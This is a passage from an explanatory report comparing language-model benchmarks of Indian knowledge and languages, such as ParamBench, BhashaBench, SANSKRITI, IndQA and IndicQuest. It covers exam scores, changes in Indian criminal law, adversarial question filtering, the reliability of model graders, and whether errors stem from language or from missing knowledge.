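Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had the highest average. With both languages combined, it did best in law (76.7%) and worst in Ayurveda (58.2%). Not every model follows that order, mainly because of finance, which was GPT-4o's worst domain and GPT-OSS-120B's best. More than 10,000 of the finance questions concern problem-solving or mathematics, so the finance score partly measures calculation. However, all five models scored roughly 10 to 20 points higher in law than in Ayurveda in each language.

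All five also did better in English than in Hindi in every domain, though the two sets contain different questions.

Scores for narrower topics partly support the idea that models struggle with distinctively Indian knowledge. Qwen3-235B got 91.6% in agricultural biotechnology and 87.9% in intellectual property law, two fields that foreign textbooks also cover. Models did poorly on Panchakarma, a set of Ayurvedic cleansing treatments. But Devane and colleagues also list seed science and human rights among the weak topics, and neither is specific to India.

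Harder questions don't obviously explain the low Ayurveda scores. Ayurveda has the largest share of questions labelled easy, 53%, and GPT-4o got only 66.4% of those right. But the labels come from GPT-OSS-120B, not from exam-takers' results, so a question labelled easy may still be hard for a trained practitioner.

### Why the two tests rank law so differently

A middling score in law can look weak or strong depending on the other subjects tested. ParamBench also covers current affairs, education and sociology, while BhashaBench V1 also covers Ayurveda and financial arithmetic. Models of similar size scored about the same on the two benchmarks' Hindi law questions. Gemma-2-27B scored 51.8% on those in BhashaBench V1 as a base model and 42.0% after instruction tuning, and the newer Gemma3-27B scored 48.2% on those in ParamBench.

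BhashaBench's best law scores, around 77%, come from stronger models than any tested in ParamBench, and about 70% of BhashaBench's law questions are in English. Its exams also cover a wider range of levels, including law school entrance tests, the bar exam, and recruitment exams for judges in several states, while ParamBench draws mainly on an exam for future university teachers.

A third study, *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), tested two of ParamBench's models in English on past papers of CLAT PG, the entrance test for master's programmes at India's national law universities. The test has 120 questions, with one mark for a right answer and a quarter of a mark deducted for a wrong one. Gemma3-27B averaged 69.8 marks and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 82.3. Depending on how many questions each model skipped, Gemma got between 58% and 67% right, and Llama between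 69% and 75%. Both had scored about 48% on ParamBench's Hindi law questions. The difference could come from the language, the level of the exam or both, but it is large enough to show that no single score describes how well a model knows Indian law.

### Results on Indian law exams

Scores on these exams have risen quickly. *Aalap* (2024), a paper on an AI assistant for Indian legal work, tested models on 1,158 questions from the All India Bar Examination, most of which test recall. GPT-3.5 scored 58.7%, above the pass mark of 40%. The small open model Mistral 7B scored 23.5%, no better than guessing.

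By 2025 the best models were beating the best human candidates on multiple-choice law exams. Juvekar and colleagues gave 14 models 6,218 questions from law school entrance tests and exams for judges in Delhi, and marked the answers under the official rules. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 102.8 marks on CLAT PG, while the top human scorers averaged 88.6. CLAT PG covers the core of an Indian law degree, including constitutional, family, property and labour law. The result suggests that law is not a weak subject for every model, and it provides a comparison with human candidates that MILU lacks.

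The results for the Delhi exams are less reliable. Juvekar and colleagues report that Gemini beat the top candidates there by even more, but they note in their appendix that the Delhi authorities have not released the top candidates' marks. One row of the results gives Gemini 151.75 marks on a paper with a maximum of 150.

Gemini did less well on written answers. Five Advocates-on-Record, the only lawyers who may file cases in India's Supreme Court, graded its answers to three papers of their own qualifying exam alongside those of the top human candidate, without knowing which came from a model. All five gave Gemini the lower total, although three gave it a higher mark on professional ethics. Across the three models in this part of the study, the graders found answers that omitted precedents or included citations with no clear bearing on the question.

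*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) found a similar division between legal skills. Advanced law students compared models' work with a junior lawyer's. The models often matched or beat the lawyer at drafting and at spotting legal issues, but they frequently made things up in specialised research. A multiple-choice exam tests whether a model can recognise the right rule among four options, but not whether it can name the judgment that established the rule.

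### When the law changes

A correct answer about law can also become wrong overnight, which rarely happens in music or history. On 1 July 2024 India replaced its main criminal statutes. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita replaced the Indian Penal Code of 1860, and other new laws replaced the code of criminal procedure and the Evidence Act of 1872. Parliament had passed them the previous December, according to JURIST's *India post-colonial criminal codes come into force* (2024).

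Much of the change is renumbering, but some of the rules changed too. Murder, for example, moved from section 302 to section 103. Chambers' *Litigation 2025*, a guide for lawyers, notes that under the old code a wife could accuse her husband of rape only if she was under 15, and that the new code raises this age to 18. Section 69 of the new code also makes it a crime to obtain sex through deceit, such as a false promise of marriage.

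An answer key from 2018 can therefore be wrong about the law today. If an old paper asks which section punishes murder, the options date from before the change, so a model that picks section 302 gets the mark. The same answer would mislead someone who asked about a murder committed this year, so scores on old papers may overstate how accurately models answer questions about current law. Where the rule itself has changed, a model that gives the up-to-date answer may lose a mark.

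The old answers still apply to cases that the police registered before the change, which stay under the old laws (Onmanorama, 2024). Courts will need both sets of rules for years, and the right answer depends on when the case was registered, which an exam question may not mention.

Most of the law exam papers in these tests are older than the new codes. The UGC-NET papers in ParamBench end in 2018, and BhashaBench's bar exam papers end in 2021. The exams for Delhi judges in both BhashaBench and the study by Juvekar and colleagues go no further than 2023. *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset that links the facts of Indian court cases to the statutes that apply, also uses sections of the old penal code. The old sections make sense for old cases, but they can't show whether a model knows the new ones.

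The training text has the same weakness, because more than 160 years of judgments, textbooks and exam guides refer to the old penal code and only the most recent writing refers to its replacement. A model could be trained on a vast amount of Indian legal text and still give the old section number. More of this text would help only if enough of it were recent.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) looked for this effect in contract law. In early 2026, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI and Perplexity were given 60 short disputes. Ten involved specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Judges used to have wide discretion over such orders, but a 2018 amendment made them the normal remedy. ChatGPT got seven of these ten cases right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. On each of two other sets of ten cases, about long-settled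 rules for forming a contract, the three systems got between eight and ten right.

John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments outweigh the newer statute in the systems' answers, but their evidence is thin. Each set has only ten cases, so a difference of two or three answers could easily be chance. The test also involves whether the amendment covers contracts made before it, which the courts have not settled. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, so its mistakes may not come from its training text.

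### States, food and clothing

*SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested culture more broadly, without using exam papers. Forty annotators wrote 21,853 multiple-choice questions about India's 28 states and 8 union territories (regions under the central government), under 16 headings such as cuisine, festivals, costume and medicine. They took their facts from Wikipedia, the *Times of India*, a site on arts and culture, and websites about travel and customs.

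GPT-4o averaged 87% on SANSKRITI and Llama-3.1-70B 86%, far above any overall score in ParamBench. This is probably partly because every fact in SANSKRITI was already on a public website, and developers take much of their training text from such sites. The test can show which published facts a model hasn't learned, but it doesn't cover facts that nobody has put online.

Scores also depended on what the question asked for. GPT-4o scored 96% on general knowledge and 93% on naming the country a custom or object comes from. In a test about India, that country is presumably almost always India, so a model can do well on these questions while knowing little. The right Indian state is harder to guess, and GPT-4o's score fell to 80% when it had to name one.

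Models did worst on Sikkim, Arunachal Pradesh and Tripura in the north-east, and on Bihar and Jharkhand in the east. They did relatively well on Delhi and Maharashtra. Maji and colleagues observed that states with world-famous cities tended to score better. Population can't be the main reason, because Bihar is one of India's most populous states. Of the 16 headings, models scored high on religion, medicine and "cultural common sense" (shared knowledge and social norms), and low on costume, cuisine and art.

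Some of the results for small models look like technical failures. SmolLM-1.7B averaged 16%, well below random guessing. Gemma-2-2b scored 81% on naming a country but only 20% on general knowledge, the easiest kind of question for most other models. The larger models' results are therefore a better guide to which topics are hard.

### Well-known facts and specialist ones

Models score higher on medicine in SANSKRITI, a heading that also covers traditional healing, than on Ayurveda in BhashaBench V1, where scores are low. This is probably because SANSKRITI's questions are less specialized. SANSKRITI tests facts that a general website would mention, while BhashaBench includes the national entrance exam for postgraduate training in Ayurveda.

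The same contrast appears in law, history and music, where Llama-3.3-70B scored 25 to 28 points lower on ParamBench's postgraduate questions than the earlier Llama-3.1-70B did on MILU's Hindi questions, many of which come from recruitment exams for government jobs. Part of the gap may arise because the MILU scores are five-shot and the ParamBench scores are zero-shot. But the level of the exam seems to matter about as much as the subject.

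Models score lower on music than on law and history at both levels. They do comparatively well on religion wherever it appears. It is Gemma3-27B's second-best subject in ParamBench, after current affairs, and Llama-3.1-70B's best humanities subject in MILU's Indian languages. It is also among the highest-scoring headings in SANSKRITI. Belonging to Indian culture evidently does not by itself make a subject hard for models. Across the tests, models do well on facts that many people write about, such as national news and the major religions, and worse on facts that matter mainly to specialists or to the people of one region.

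This is what we would expect if scores depend on how often a fact appears in the training text. But specialist questions are also hard for people, and human marks would only partly separate the two explanations. UGC-NET candidates choose the subject they have studied, so their marks would compare trained percussionists with trained sociologists. A language model has to take both papers, including the percussion paper that a good sociologist would probably fail.

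## What happens when models must explain instead of choosing an answer?

Models score much lower when they must explain their answers, but only part of the drop comes from having to write. GPT-4o averaged 74% on MILU's multiple-choice questions in Indian languages and 87% on SANSKRITI's. It scored 20% on IndQA, OpenAI's test of written answers about Indian culture, according to Adda247's *IndQA*, a summary on an Indian exam-preparation site. But OpenAI had kept only questions that most of its strongest models, including GPT-4o, failed to answer acceptably. The score also depends on how another model grades the answers.

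### Recognising an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, it will score about 70%. If partial knowledge lets it rule out two options on each remaining question, it will score about 80%.

Multiple-choice options contain the answer, so the model only has to recognise it. Suppose the question is which sweet from Karnataka is made with three ingredients, and the options are Mysore pak, rasgulla, petha and modak. Anyone who knows that Mysore is a city in Karnataka can pick Mysore pak without having heard of the sweet. Without the options, they would have to know the sweet's name.

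A small model can do well when it chooses from given answers and very badly when it must supply its own. Surana, Maji and colleagues (2026), in *VIRAASAT*, gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B a sample of 2,183 multiple-choice questions from SANSKRITI, and it got 81% right. On their own test, which required it to name a dish, festival or monument, it got less than 4%. The format can't account for the whole gap, because the two tests use different questions and VIRAASAT's take two steps to answer. Another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, also did badly on short written answers, scoring about 18% on *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026).

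### Two facts in a row

VIRAASAT tests whether a model can connect two facts about Indian culture. Thirteen university students from different states collected more than 700 "artefacts", including festivals, dishes, temples and people, and wrote a short description of each. They stored the artefacts in a knowledge graph, a database of links between items, which connects each one to its state and to one of 13 headings, such as cuisine or history.

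Software then picks two artefacts from the same state but under different headings, and puts a clue to each into a question template. People correct the wording and check that the clues don't give too much away. This produced 3,218 questions, all in English, and together they cover every Indian state and union territory.

One question asks which savoury fried bread, made mainly from powdered rice, comes from the state where people celebrate Baha Parab, the spring festival of the Santhal people. The model has to work out that the state is Jharkhand and then name the bread, dhooska. The table shows how often, in per cent, six models got each part right without any training on the test.

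| Model | Right state | Right final answer | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.7 | 35.2 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.4 | 34.6 | 32.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Sarvam-1 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 2.2 |

These models are small or old, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. The pattern of errors is more informative. Most of the models identified the right state far more often than they got the final answer right. Even when Gemini named the right state, its final answer was correct only 38% of the time. In one example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on VIRAASAT questions correctly placed the Mysore Dasara festival in Karnataka, but when asked for the state's three-ingredient sweet, it answered "Pocharellu" instead of Mysore pak.

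Surana and colleagues describe this as a failure of reasoning about facts that are rare in the training data. But once a model has identified the state, little reasoning remains. It has to recall a local dish, dance or festival that fits the description, and there are hundreds of these, compared with only 36 states and territories. The models therefore seem more likely to be missing facts than to be unable to combine them. Asking about each step separately would help to distinguish between these explanations.

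Exact-match scoring may add to the gap, because names of local dishes often have several English spellings. Dhooska, for instance, is also spelled "dhuska". State names are more standard, so strict matching would mostly lower the scores for final answers.

Sarvam-1 got the state wrong in about two thirds of the cases where its final answer was right, so the clue to the final answer was sometimes enough without identifying the state correctly.

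### What the extra training taught

Training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,252 of the questions with ordinary worked solutions raised the share of test questions on which it got both parts right from under 2% to 36.7%. Training with the researchers' own method, Symbolic Chain-of-Manipulation, raised it to 57.5%.

The method trains a model on worked solutions that imitate a search of the graph, and the model learns to write out similar searches. The steps are to look up the first artefact, find its state, list that state's dishes or festivals with their descriptions, and pick the one that fits the clue. As another model generated these solutions, a checking program corrected any wrong step, such as a search in the wrong state.

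The model may also have learned facts from the training examples. The training and test questions draw on the same 700 or so artefacts, so a list of Karnataka's dishes in a training example could contain the answer to a test question. In a smaller experiment, with 1,000 training examples and 100 test questions, Surana and colleagues removed the searches and their results from the worked solutions. The share of questions with both parts right fell from 52% to 9%. They attribute the drop to the missing search steps, but removing those steps also removed the lists of facts.

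The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the SANSKRITI sample by only 4 points, to 85%. Researchers could find out how much of the larger gain on VIRAASAT comes from better reasoning by keeping some artefacts out of all the training examples and testing the model on those.

### How IndQA scores an explanation

IndQA asks for more than a name. Its 2,278 questions call for reasoning about Indian culture and everyday life, and the answers can be as long as an ordinary chatbot reply. The experts who wrote them include a Telugu actor and screenwriter with more than 750 films, the editor of a Kannada dictionary, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. They covered ten domains:

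- architecture and design
- arts and culture
- everyday life
- food and cuisine
- history
- law and ethics
- literature and linguistics
- media and entertainment
- religion and spirituality
- sports and recreation

None of these is a science, so IndQA can't show whether models know Indian humanities less well than physics or chemistry.

Each question comes with an English translation, an ideal answer and a rubric, which lists what a good answer should include or avoid. The experts gave each criterion points according to its importance, and other experts reviewed their work. A model then checks whether the answer being graded meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

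Suppose, for example, that a question asks why people in Kerala celebrate Onam. The criteria and points below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that Onam marks the yearly return of the legendary king Mahabali | 8 | No |
| Explains that the god Vishnu, as the dwarf Vamana, had sent him to the underworld | 6 | No |
| Mentions the feast served on banana leaves | 4 | Yes |
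| Does not confuse Onam with Pongal, a Tamil harvest festival | 2 | Yes |

An answer that says Onam is Kerala's harvest festival and describes its flower carpets and banana-leaf feast earns 6 points out of 20, or 30%. Everything in it is true and it meets half the criteria, but it leaves out the legend, which is worth most of the points. An answer that told only the legend would earn 16 points, or 80%. A one-line answer that said almost nothing would still earn the 2 points for avoiding a mistake.

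A rubric score therefore measures how much of what the expert wanted appears in the answer, not the share of the answer's statements that are correct. A different expert might have divided the points differently.

### What a score of 35% means

Before accepting a question, OpenAI tested it on its strongest models of the time: GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This adversarial filtering leaves room for later models to improve, but it also removes most of the questions the tested models could already answer.

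Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and the filter discards the 800 that the models answer well. A new model might score 35% on the remaining 200 and 95% on the discarded 800. Its published score would be 35%, but its average over all 1,000 questions would be 83%. If the filter had discarded only 200 questions, the same scores on the kept and discarded questions would give an overall average of 47%.

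OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of discarded questions, so readers can't calculate the average from the published score. Even that average wouldn't measure what share of Indian culture a model knows, because OpenAI asked the experts for difficult questions rather than typical ones.

The table gives the overall scores at IndQA's launch in November 2025, as listed by Adda247. Adda247's summary omits English from the list of languages, which is a reason for some caution about the scores.

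| Model | Score (%) | Used in the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 34.9 | For some questions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7 | No |
| Grok 4 | 28.5 | No |
| OpenAI o3 | 28.1 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 20.3 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1 | No |

GPT-4o and o3 score well above zero on questions chosen partly based on their failures. One reason is that an answer that is unacceptable overall can still earn some points. Another is that the filter required only a majority of the models to fail, so one of them may have answered well.

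The filter also distorts comparisons between companies. If two equally good models each answer 60% of the questions correctly but don't miss the same ones, keeping only the questions that one model missed will make the other look better. OpenAI warns that its selection may put its own models at a disadvantage in this way, so GPT-5's lead of less than a point over Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't show which model is better at answering questions about India.

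Filtering also makes progress over time harder to measure. GPT-5 scored nearly 15 points higher than GPT-4o, but filtering used GPT-4o on every question and GPT-5 on only some, which may have widened the gap. At least some of the improvement between generations is real, because GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o and was not used in filtering, scored lower than GPT-4o.

### Why the scores don't rank languages

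According to Adda247, GPT-5 scored about 45% in Hindi and 44% in Hinglish, and scores were lowest in Bengali and Telugu. Each language has its own questions, so these scores don't show that GPT-5 is worse at Bengali than at Hindi.

The filter can distort the comparison further. If models are good at a language, they answer more of its questions acceptably, so the filter discards more of them and leaves only the hardest. If models answer 90 of 100 questions well in one language and 50 of 100 in another, the test keeps 10 questions in the stronger language and 50 in the weaker one. A new model could easily do worse on those 10 questions than on the 50.

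Bengali's low IndQA scores give some reason to suspect such an effect. A shortage of text is unlikely to explain them, because Bengali has plenty of digital text by Indian standards and GPT-4o did almost as well in Bengali as in Hindi on MILU.

### Few scores for newer models

OpenAI said it would share results for future models, but its IndQA page still had none in November 2026. The launch scores are a year old and predate the models people now use. No other test has provided current results. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* rated how well different abilities are tested, partly by counting how many leading global models had reported scores. It omitted this measure for Indic languages because it found no global benchmark to use.

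A smaller test with rubrics has produced higher scores. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) has 300 open-ended questions on constitutional law, history, health, agriculture and state government, each with four grading criteria, and uses a model to grade the answers. Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model from Sarvam AI, came first with 60%. That score isn't comparable with GPT-5's 35%, which came from different questions and rubrics. *Inspect India Evals* attributes Sarvam-M's lead partly to a better grasp of regional traditions and festivals, but none of the five topics is about festivals.

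Voice of India, a platform that AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI launched on 4 August 2026, may provide independent scores. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), it will test speech systems and language models, including for cultural appropriateness and reasoning about Indian law.

### Can a model grade the answers?

A grader that is weak in Odia or favors a certain style of answer could raise or lower IndQA's scores without any change in the models' knowledge. OpenAI didn't report in its announcement how often its grader agrees with the experts. Researchers have often found this kind of agreement to be weak on other tests in Indian languages.

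*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language, half about local culture and the rest about health and finance. Three native speakers and GPT-4 judged each item, either by picking the better of two answers or by scoring a single answer for language, quality and invented facts. The table shows their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

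| Task and type of question | Agreement among people | Agreement between people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better answer, culture | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Picking the better answer, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Scoring one answer, culture | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Scoring one answer, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 was least reliable at scoring single answers to questions about culture. People agreed with one another almost as much on these questions as on the others, so the questions weren't much more subjective. Watts and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lacked the cultural knowledge to judge the answers.

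GPT-4 also missed invented facts. When people had marked both answers in a pair as containing invented facts, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time. It also favoured its own answers, ranking itself 1.4 places higher on average than people did. Its overall ranking of the models was still fairly close to the human ranking, so a model judge can sort strong models from weak ones and be wrong about many individual answers.

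Model judges newer than GPT-4 still have this problem. *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) tested 17 models, including GPT-5, on more than 23,000 everyday questions about health, law, education and finance in 11 languages. Native speakers made about 150,000 assessments, and four open models also judged the answers. The rankings by people and by models had a correlation of only 0.27, where 1 would mean the same order.

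The model judges and native speakers disagreed most about GPT-5. The model judges ranked it first, both when they scored single answers and when they compared two. Native speakers who scored single answers ranked it last of the 14 models they assessed. Its answers were often long, full of jargon and too general to help someone in India. But when native speakers compared two answers, they ranked GPT-5 second.

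How people rated GPT-5 therefore depended heavily on how the researchers asked them. The single-answer scores were also close, with only 0.25 points between the best and worst models on a 1-to-3 scale, so small differences could change the order. Neither ranking directly measures accuracy. In a pilot study, the native speakers found it hard to judge whether answers were factually correct, so Bhat and colleagues instead asked them whether they would trust the answers.

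Some mistakes were obvious to people who knew the local context. One Bengali question asked whether it was safe to pay an electricity bill online, and the model's answer recommended bKash and Nagad, which are payment services in Bangladesh. A multiple-choice question with only Indian options would not have revealed this error.

Examples can make a model a better judge of answers. When Bhat and colleagues showed Sarvam-M some answers with the scores that people had given them, its rankings moved much closer to the human rankings, with GPT-5 falling from first place to sixth.

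IndQA's grader has an easier task than these judges, who had only general instructions about what makes a good answer. A grader that understands the language can check whether an answer mentions King Mahabali without knowing the legend. The weak agreement in *Samiksha* may therefore overstate the problem for IndQA, though only a comparison with expert graders could confirm that.

Under a rubric, a good answer that the expert didn't foresee may earn few points. This matters most for customs that vary within India. *Common to Whom?* (2026) accounts for this variation by recording where people in five regions agree, within a region and across the country, on questions about food, festivals, clothing and other parts of daily life. IndQA's experts wrote about their own regions, which should help if the question makes clear which region it is about. Otherwise, a model that correctly describes a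 Punjabi wedding custom could lose points because the expert had Bengal in mind.

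## Is the problem the language or the knowledge?

Both are problems, and how much each matters depends on the model and the kind of fact. Small models often recall a general fact in English but miss it in Assamese or Telugu. Models get many questions about India wrong even in English, and one recent open model did slightly better on them in Hindi than in English.

Models scored lower in Indian languages than in English on MILU and BhashaBench V1, but most of the questions differed between the languages, so these benchmarks can't show whether language or knowledge caused the gap. Separating the two requires testing models on the same questions in English and an Indian language.

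### Four scores that tell the causes apart

Researchers need to test each model on general facts and on facts about India, asking about both in English and in an Indian language such as Tamil. This gives four scores per model. The table shows invented scores, as the percentage of correct answers, for questions that require written answers, so guessing rarely helps.

| What is wrong | General facts, English | General facts, Tamil | Facts about India, English | Facts about India, Tamil |
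|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks facts about India | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| The model has the facts but can't reach them in Tamil | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| The model learned its facts about India mainly from Tamil text | 80 | 50 | 40 | 60 |

If the model never learned a fact, it fails in both languages, because translating the question can't supply the answer. If it learned the fact but can't retrieve it in Tamil, only the Tamil score drops, and it also drops on questions about general facts.

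When both problems are present, the size of the drop in points can be misleading. In the third row, switching to Tamil lowers the score by 30 points on general facts and only 15 on facts about India, but the model loses three eighths of its correct answers in both cases. The drop is smaller on facts about India because the model had fewer correct answers there before the switch.

The last row reverses the usual pattern. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) describes models that answer a question correctly in its original language and give a plausible but wrong answer to its English translation.

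The comparison also requires general and Indian questions of equal difficulty, which are hard to write. Studies of Indian languages have mostly covered one half of the comparison at a time.

### A complete comparison, for Nigeria

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) controlled for difficulty in *NaijaFacts* by asking the same questions about different countries. They gave eight models 100 questions about official statistics, such as a country's fertility rate. They asked each question about Nigeria, the UK and the US, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. The table shows the models' average percentage scores in English and Yoruba.

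| Country | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2 | 26.6 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 27.5 |
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 11.2 |

In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the other two countries. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered the Nigeria score by only 9 points, so missing knowledge was the larger problem. But after the switch, the number of correct answers fell by 44% to 47% for each of the three countries, as in the third row of the invented table.

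Afolabi and colleagues also asked questions in Yoruba and let the models answer in English. This raised the average by less than 2 points, so they concluded that a model that answers incorrectly in Yoruba hasn't learned the fact. That conclusion is too strong, because the same models got nearly twice as many Nigerian questions right in English. The models must have learned some of the facts they missed in Yoruba, and may have misinterpreted the questions.

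Whether language or knowledge is the larger problem also depends on the kind of fact. In English questions about all 54 African countries, the strongest model got 98% right on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues point out that an earlier test of everyday African culture, Afri-MCQA, found language to be the larger problem. Models know a good deal about everyday culture, so with a weak command of the language they miss more questions they could otherwise answer.

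### General facts in Indian languages

The best evidence on general facts in Indian languages comes from IndicKLAR, a test by Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026). They machine-translated 2,619 questions into 18 Indian languages and tested nine open models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was up to 50 percentage points lower in an Indian language than in English, and some smaller models fell to about 10% in Assamese and Telugu.

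For 11 of the languages, they also wrote mixed versions of the questions, which kept each language's grammar and script but used English for the main content words. Native speakers checked both these and the ordinary translations. On average, scores on the mixed questions were within about 5 points of the English scores. Writing the whole Indian-language question in Latin letters helped much less, so the script alone was not the obstacle.

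English words in a question can't supply a fact the model never learned, so the models must have learned most of these facts but failed to recall them from the Indian-language wording. Telling a model to translate the question silently before answering also helped in most languages, but barely in Odia.

The limit on answer length may have exaggerated the gap. Each model could write at most ten tokens, and a correct answer could exceed that in a script that the tokenizer breaks into many pieces.

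Two translated versions of MMLU can't show whether larger models have the same problem. *IndicMMLU-Pro* (KJ, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) translates MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, into nine languages. GPT-4o scored from 38% in Tamil to 45% in Hindi, while most of the other models scored between 10% and 13%, about what they would get by guessing. The results include no English scores, so they don't show how much accuracy any model lost.

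*Inspect India Evals* does include English, and it covers 29 MMLU subjects in 16 languages. But its pilot scores are almost useless for comparing languages, because each run used only five questions and a single answer could move a score by 20 points. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% in English and 60% in Gujarati. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 50% in Hindi, which is impossible with five right-or-wrong answers, so the scoring must have left some out.

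The humanities questions in these tests, like those in other translations of MMLU, don't measure knowledge of India. *Inspect India Evals* lists only "global facts" and European history under humanities, and *IndicMMLU-Pro* keeps the questions from its American source.

### Facts about India in ten languages

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, from August 2026, tests knowledge of India in every language it covers. It has 3,471 questions with answers of one to five words, such as which folk song people in Chhattisgarh sing to the deities Shiva and Durga. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions from school textbooks, exam guides and reference books, and checked them. Three people then removed 20–25% of the questions that had passed the automatic checks. GPT-5.4 Mini translated the rest into 19 Indic languages.

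The researchers tested six models in English, but only two of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Sarvam 30B, in Indic languages. They published results for nine of these languages. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

Gemma 4's results in six of the nine languages look unreliable. Its reported 69.3% on the 233 art questions in Assamese would mean 161.5 correct answers, which is impossible. Its Assamese score is also between 0.7 and 0.9 points above its Telugu score in all nine domains, a gap that would vary much more in real scores. The table therefore uses only Hindi and Gujarati, where the numbers are possible.

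| Domain | Gemma, English | Gemma, Hindi | Gemma, Gujarati | Sarvam, English | Sarvam, Hindi | Sarvam, Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 72.7 | 80.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 50.4 | 52.0 |
| Commercial studies | 75.2 | 69.9 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 58.8 | 56.2 |
| Science | 68.3 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 64.6 | 45.8 | 47.4 |
| Art | 70.0 | 70.4 | 65.2 | 48.5 | 41.2 | 45.1 |
| History | 65.1 | 68.4 | 59.2 | 48.6 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
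| Culture | 65.2 | 69.9 | 63.9 | 44.4 | 36.0 | 40.8 |
| Geography | 59.3 | 63.5 | 52.1 | 45.9 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Law | 50.8 | 62.3 | 43.1 | 31.2 | 28.3 | 33.6 |
| Sports | 38.1 | 43.6 | 42.9 | 34.1 | 24.9 | 23.4 |
| All questions | 62.2 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 48.7 | 38.6 | 40.7 |

Most of each model's error rate is already present in English. Gemma misses 38% of the English questions, and its score drops only 4 points in Gujarati. Sarvam misses 51% in English, and its score drops 8 points in Gujarati, 10 in Hindi and more than 15 in Tamil, its weakest language.

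Sarvam's problem seems to be mainly language in science and knowledge in law. Its science score drops by 19 points from English to Hindi, so it seems to have learned many science facts that it fails to recall in Hindi. Its law score is about 30% in all three languages, which suggests it lacks the facts. Gemma doesn't follow this pattern, as its law score varies more by language than its score in any other domain.

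Gemma's higher score in Hindi is surprising. Some Indian facts may have appeared more often in its Hindi training text, or the judge may have been more lenient in Hindi. The researchers didn't check the judge's decisions against human ones. The judge also had instructions to reject answers in the wrong language, so part of Sarvam's drop could come from correct answers it gave in English.

These results don't show whether the models know less about India than about other countries. The researchers asked for difficult questions about India and didn't write equally difficult ones about, say, France.

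### When the scoring rule changes the answer

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* also scored the English answers by two mechanical rules. One requires the reply to contain the exact wording of the correct answer, and the other requires it to contain all the words of the correct answer in any order. The table shows the percentage of replies each rule counted as correct.

| Model | Exact wording | All words present | Model judge |
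|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.0 | 62.2 | 86.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.3 | 37.5 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 37.8 | 37.5 | 60.1 |
| Sarvam 30B | 27.7 | 27.9 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 17.9 | 35.4 |

The mechanical rules lower every score by 17 to 25 points but barely change the models' ranking. Gemini may have an inflated lead because it also generated the questions.

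The scoring rule matters more when comparing subjects. Gemma 4 did better in science than in law when scored by the judge (68% vs. 51%), but worse when scored by exact wording (35% vs. 44%). GPT-5.4 Mini's results reverse in the same way. "Science" here means India's contributions to science, such as an instrument described in an old astronomical treatise.

Variant spellings probably explain much of the reversal. Many law answers are dates or fixed English names, while other answers are Indian words with more than one spelling, such as *waghnakh* or *vagh nakh*, the metal claws that the Maratha ruler Shivaji used as a weapon. Variant spellings may also have lowered scores on VIRAASAT. The judge's scores are therefore more reliable, but exact matching alone would suggest that these two models know Indian law better than Indian science.

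### Grammar questions and literature questions

Another approach is to compare questions about a language with questions about facts, all written in that language. Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *INDICPARAM*, which has 13,207 multiple-choice questions in 11 languages with little digital text, plus a set that mixes Sanskrit and English. The questions come from the language papers of UGC-NET, the exam for university teachers. The researchers labelled each question as testing either factual knowledge or understanding of the language.

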